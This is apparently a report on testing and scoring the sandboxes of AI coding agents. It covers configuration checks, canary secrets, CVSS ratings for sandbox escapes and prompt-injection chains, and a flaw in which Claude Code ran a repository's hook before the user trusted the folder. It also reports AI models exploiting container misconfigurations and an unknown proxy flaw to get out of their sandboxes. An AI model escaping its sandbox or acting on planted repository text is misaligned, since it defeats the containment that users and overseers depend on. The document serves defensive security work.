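The correct result of a test depends on the product's defaults. With Anthropic's default settings for Claude Code's sandbox, a command can read a dummy file in `~/.aws`, so the administrator must block that directory before the read should fail. One documented configuration blocks the whole home directory and then allows `.`. In the project's settings file, `.` means the project, but in the user's settings it means `~/.claude`, so the project stays unreadable. Testing reads that should succeed would reveal this error.

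Git worktrees, which let several working directories share one repository, can cause a false alarm. In a linked worktree, Claude Code's sandbox permits writes to the main repository's `.git` directory, which is outside the working directory, but blocks writes to the `hooks` directory and `config` file inside it. The test should therefore try to write to those two.

The taxonomy's test program, `ast-probe`, runs inside a sandbox and produces scores. To test for write access, it opens and closes a file without writing to it. It records the names and lengths of environment variables but not their values. Its assessment of the running example would be wrong in several ways. It can't detect logs kept outside the container, and it gives no credential score if it finds no credentials to examine. It may also report strong control over actions merely because the code isn't root and the root file system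 is read-only.

Updates can undo any of these results, so the administrator should rerun the tests after every update. The US agencies' October practices also recommend checking the monitors, logging, allowlists and shutdown mechanism before restarting agents after an incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They suggest placing canaries, such as the fake secret above, where only an agent outside its limits would touch them. Measuring the time from when the agent touches the canary to when the job's last process ends would also test the response, which the taxonomy leaves out.

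These tests find wrong settings but not unknown software flaws. The settings are still worth checking. In March 2026, researchers using SandboxEscapeBench reported that AI models could exploit known container misconfigurations but solved none of the kernel-level scenarios under the conditions tested, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*. The kernel-level result is a poor guide to newer models. By July, agents in OpenAI's evaluation had exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy, according to TechRadar.

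### How reviewers judge vulnerability reports

Reviewers usually rate a reported flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 and above are critical. Version 3.1 includes a scope metric, which records whether a flaw in one component can harm something beyond that component's authority. An escape from a container or VM to the host counts as a change in scope.

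Suppose a flaw lets code in job 7 become root on the host, is easy to exploit and gives complete control. The score depends on how the reviewer describes the attacker's starting point:

| Description of the flaw | Attacker's starting point | Scope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary local flaw | Runs code under an ordinary account | Unchanged | 7.8, high |
| Sandbox escape | Runs code under an ordinary account | Changed | 8.8, high |
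| Escape that begins with planted text | Has no account, and needs a user to run the agent on a planted file | Changed | 9.6, critical |

For the ordinary flaw, CVSS adds an impact score and an exploitability score, then rounds up to one decimal place, so 5.873 + 1.835 = 7.708 becomes 7.8. A changed scope raises both scores slightly and multiplies their sum by 1.08, so 1.08 × (6.048 + 2.012) = 8.705 becomes 8.8. For planted text, the exploitability score rises to 2.835, and the result is 9.6.

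Crossing the sandbox boundary adds one point to the score and leaves the label at "high". Scoring the attack from the planted text changes the label, but that score combines two weaknesses, the prompt injection and the sandbox escape, so the reviewer should present it as a chain. CVSS version 4.0, published in 2023, replaces the earlier scope metric with separate ratings for harm to the flawed system and harm to systems beyond it. This suits sandboxes better, because a flaw may leave a disposable container unharmed but seriously damage the host.

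#### When running code is the product's purpose

Many security reports about agents assume an attacker who can already run code in the sandbox, and reviewers disagree about whether these reports count as vulnerabilities. Those who reject them argue that coding agents are meant to run code. In their view, a report that shows only that a malicious repository can make the agent run a command in its sandbox describes something the sandbox was built to contain.

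A sandbox is useful only if it contains hostile code that is already running, so a vendor can't dismiss a report just because it assumes such code. It is fairer to compare the attacker's rights before and after using the flaw, and to check whether the code gains more access than the vendor promised to allow. In Codex's CVE-2025-59532, the code could already change the workspace, but the flaw let the model's choice of directory move the sandbox boundary, which clearly gave the code more access. In Docker Sandboxes, becoming root in the guest isn't a flaw, because Docker lets the agent do that and relies on the hypervisor for isolation.

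Between these cases, whether a flaw deserves a rating depends on which boundaries the vendor claims. Anthropic closed the report about Cowork's shared file system as informative, although it says that Cowork's outer protections should hold even if an agent has root in the guest. A route from guest root to the host's files would therefore deserve a rating, though a lower one than a flaw that any process could use. Reviewers should not require an escape from the VM, since CVE-2026-136998 could expose a user's keys without one.

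#### Code that ran before the user agreed

The three reports about Claude Code from mid-2025 to January 2026 all involve the timing of its trust prompt. In the most direct case, a developer copies a repository to review someone's proposed change. The repository's settings file, `.claude/settings.json`, defines a hook, which is a command that Claude Code runs automatically. Claude Code read this file at startup, before it asked whether the developer trusted the folder, so the attacker's command ran before the developer could answer. Anthropic says that in the other cases, Claude Code similarly processed input from the folder before the developer had decided whether to trust it.

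The reports count as vulnerabilities under the before-and-after comparison, even if Claude Code runs project hooks by design. A repository's author should have no rights on a developer's computer until the developer accepts the folder, and the flaw let the author run code there before that. It is less certain how much the fix helps in practice, because the same hook can run once the developer accepts, and users who approve nearly every permission prompt may well accept most folders too.

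Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its configuration like requests from the internet. A reviewer following this advice lists everything the service reads before each check. To test whether a product runs a repository's code before the user trusts it, an administrator can open a repository whose hook only creates an empty marker file, then refuse to trust the folder. If the marker exists afterward, the product ran the hook too early.
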